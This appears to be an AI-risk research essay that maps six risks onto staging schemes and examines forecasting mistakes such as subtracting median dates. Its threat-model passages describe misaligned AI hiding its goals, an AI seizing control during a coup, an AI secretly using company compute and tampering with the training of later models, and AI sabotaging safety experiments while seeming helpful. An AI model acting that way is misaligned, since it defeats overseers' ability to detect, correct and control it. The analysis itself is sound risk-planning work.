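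The window could also close if somebody takes power. If that person's machines never rebel or age, this may be a point of no return. But a successful plot might not end the danger from AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* notes that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. An AI with its own goals could take over at that moment.

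Filan hoped that companies able to train an AI to hide its loyalty to them would be deterred by the fear that it was hiding other goals too. Davidson was not convinced, because a company could train a model to pass particular tests and still have harder ones that the model had never seen. He strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI can deceive its developers on its own initiative, because people can put a large research effort into hiding a loyalty, while a scheming AI would have to hide its goals without help. If he is right, people could use AI to seize power before AI could take over on its own, and work on detecting hidden loyalties is urgent even for someone who mainly fears misalignment.

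### Why the gap between medians is misleading

Placing a risk between two milestones also requires estimating the time between them. Subtracting one median date from the other can overstate this gap, and probably does for Cotra's two parity dates. An example with five equally likely worlds shows how this happens.

| World | First milestone | Years until the second | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
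| A | 2027 | 8 | 2035 |
| B | 2028 | 5 | 2033 |
| C | 2030 | 1 | 2031 |
| D | 2035 | 1 | 2036 |
| E | 2045 | 1 | 2046 |

The median gap between the two milestones is one year, even though the median date is 2030 for the first and 2035 for the second. Subtracting the median dates gives the wrong gap, five years, because 2030 comes from world C and 2035 comes from world A.

Someone who made this mistake and expected five years might plan a three-year safety programme to begin at the first milestone. It would finish in time in worlds A and B, but in the other three, the second milestone would arrive two years before the programme ended.

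The forecasts of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, have this feature. In his episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat people at every job in about 2033. But he also said that once the first happened, the second would probably follow within a year. He explained that "the difference between medians is bigger than the median difference between milestones".

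Whether the two figures differ depends on which worlds have the long gaps. If worlds A, B and C had gaps of one year, D had five and E had eight, the second milestone would have a median date of 2031. Subtracting the first milestone's median date would then give one year, which is the correct median gap. Greenblatt expects something closer to this pattern, writing in a footnote to the Redwood Research forecast that an early first milestone makes a short gap more likely. So part of the discrepancy in Greenblatt's forecast arises because the gap estimate covers only cases where AI reaches research parity before 2035. Forecasters should therefore estimate the gap directly and say which cases it covers.

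The difference between the average dates does equal the average gap. In the first example, the average dates are 2033 and early 2036, and the average gap is 3.2 years. But no world has a gap of about three years, so a planner would learn more from the full list.

### Six risks under seven orderings

To make the schemes comparable, the table below divides each into a near, a mid-term and a late stage. It splits the order of transformations into two rows because Forethought's silent and turbocharged paths give different results.

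| Scheme | Near | Mid-term | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, as Karnofsky defines it | Before the transformation | During it | After it |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI | Competent or expert AGI | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |
| Automation of AI research | Before the Automated Coder | From then until superintelligence | After superintelligence |
| Independence from human labour | Before research parity | From then until production parity | After production parity |
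| Separate threshold for each risk | Developers or governments already treat the danger as present | Some of the conditions hold | Few or none hold |
| Order: silent path | Before the intelligence explosion | During it | After it |
| Order: turbocharged path | Before growth speeds up | While it speeds up | After it has sped up |

Each cell in the table gives the stage in which the danger has more likely than not become possible. The exceptions are the first row, which keeps the usual sorting, and risks that Morris and colleagues or Forethought placed themselves, which stay where they put them. "Biological attack" means an attack with a known pathogen, "seizure of power" means one in an established democracy, and "AI takeover" means that people lose control, whether or not they survive. Gradual disempowerment goes in the stage where it could become permanent.

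| Scheme | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Mass unemployment | Seizure of power | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Near | Near | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late | Late |
| Levels of AGI | Near | Near | Mid-term | Late | Late | Late |
| Automation of AI research | Near | Near | Late | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late |
| Independence from human labour | Near | Near | Mid-term | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late |
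| Separate thresholds | Near | Near | Mid-term | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late |
| Order: silent path | Near | Near | Late | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late |
| Order: turbocharged path | Near | Near | Mid-term | Mid-term | Late | Late |

Biological attack and cyberattack are near-term in every row because an attacker needs only a few abilities from the AI and doesn't have to wait for others to adopt it. Developers already treat both dangers as present. An attack with an entirely new pathogen would probably be mid-term in most rows.

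Gradual disempowerment stays in a late stage because it can become permanent only once companies and governments hardly need people, although it is easier to prevent before then.

**Mass unemployment** moves to the late stage in the two rows where AI research changes first. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Greenblatt for 80,000 Hours, suggested that AI companies may automate themselves before most other employers because they understand their own work best, pay some of the highest salaries anywhere and believe that automating research is extremely valuable. Greenblatt broadly agreed and added that they might then want most of the chips. In 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Once AI could do the research, a company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three-fifths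 for experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers.

Prices would rise, and the automation of other jobs could stall or reverse. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible mainly if AI advances quickly while chips are scarce. Companies also need customers' money to buy chips, so they probably wouldn't abandon the market altogether.

Unemployment is nevertheless mid-term in the row for human labour. Employers could replace many office workers before robots can run mines and chip factories, so mass unemployment could come after superintelligence but before production parity. The likely sequence is the same in both rows, and only the boundaries between stages differ.

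**Seizure of power** comes late on the levels of AGI scale. Morris and colleagues associate concentration of power with AI that works on its own, which they expect to require virtuoso AGI. But plotters need obedient armed systems, and governments may deploy those long before AI is that good at most cognitive tasks. The single threshold places this risk better under Karnofsky's definition, which counts surveillance and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could drive a transformation. Under Cotra's growth measure, the risk would count as near, since a coup could easily happen before world output grew by 20 percent a year.

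**AI takeover** comes earlier when the stages are based on research or human labour than when they are based on AI's general level of ability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt described how an AI doing most of a company's research could secretly use some of the company's computers and tamper with the training of later models. This takes skill at AI research and access to its systems, but not superhuman ability at everything. On the turbocharged path, takeover comes late because people first get years of practice with weaker agents.

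An AI takeover might go unnoticed while it is happening. In the story Greenblatt considered most plausible, misaligned AI systems sabotage safety experiments but otherwise behave well. They cure diseases and build up industry, and people gladly hand them more and more control. Takeover would then belong in the mid-term if risks are sorted by when people could still prevent them, but in the late stage if they are sorted by when people find out, or in no stage if people never do.

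The labels also hide some differences within a stage. Seizure of power and AI takeover are both mid-term in four of the seven rows, although Davidson has a good argument that seizure of power becomes possible sooner. If the stage between two milestones lasts one year, "mid-term" may be only a few months from "late".

### Revising the labels

Anyone who uses such a table has to keep it up to date. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

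| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80 percent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
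| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on jobs and economic growth (most forecasters, including Todd) | Not yet | Not yet |

The forecasts of AI's abilities predicted much slower progress than occurred, but the forecast of little effect on jobs and growth was right. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid progress in AI have been right, which makes it more puzzling that their predictions of social upheaval haven't come true.

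If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters shouldn't shorten their timelines for every risk by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI to be able to do most office work in six years, and employers to take another five years to adopt it. If AI improves one and a half times as fast as expected, the ability arrives after four years. Adoption still takes five, so mass unemployment would be nine years away instead of 11, which is less than a fifth closer. A danger that needs only the ability would be four years away instead of six, which is a third closer.

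Todd's scoring doesn't show that forecasts will always be too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, against an actual score of 40.7 percent. The large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 points too low, so the stage label for cyberattack was likely to be out of date even after one year.

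Earlier forecasters sometimes made the opposite mistake. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040, so the predicted wait grew from 22 years to 41. A funder who had planned around the first date would have started some work too early, though spending too early on a real danger is easier to recover from than spending too late.

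A label is easier to revise if it comes with a date and a reason. If the label is "mid-term, as of December 2026, because armies still rely on soldiers", readers know to check next year whether armies still do. If a large country has replaced a tenth of its soldiers with machines by then, the label for seizure of power should change for that country, even if the best AI models have hardly improved. If the label is just "mid-term", readers can't tell from it what to check, and may keep using it for years after the reason for it has gone.

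### The cost of too many stages

A scheme with more stages can describe the sequence of events more precisely, but each new boundary requires more estimates. Covering the six risks above would take 36 probabilities with Cotra's six milestones, compared with 12 for two milestones. Turchin and Denkenberger used eight sub-stages and left most of their table empty.

Mistakes also accumulate as a scheme adds boundaries. If a planner has an 80 percent chance of dating each boundary well enough, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting two right is 64 percent, but the chance of getting six right is only 26 percent. Real errors are probably related, since someone who is wrong about how fast AI is improving will be wrong about several milestones at once. This makes it more likely that all six dates are right, but it also means they provide much less independent information than they seem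 to.

Some stages may be shorter than the uncertainty about when they start. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) guessed that full automation of research engineering and full automation of AI research might be three months to a year and a half apart. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder later moved by more than a year in a single quarterly update. A government that wrote a separate plan for the stage between Redwood's two milestones might finish the plan after the stage had ended.

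A boundary is worth keeping if people would act differently after crossing it, could tell when they had crossed it, and would have enough time for the action to matter. For the risk of a seizure of power, the point at which armed machines begin to replace soldiers meets these conditions. A defence ministry can count the machines, and a legislature can decide whom the machines obey before the army buys more. The line between a Superhuman AI Researcher and a Superintelligent AI Researcher probably doesn't meet them for the same risk, because outsiders couldn't see the change and would need the same rules before and after it.
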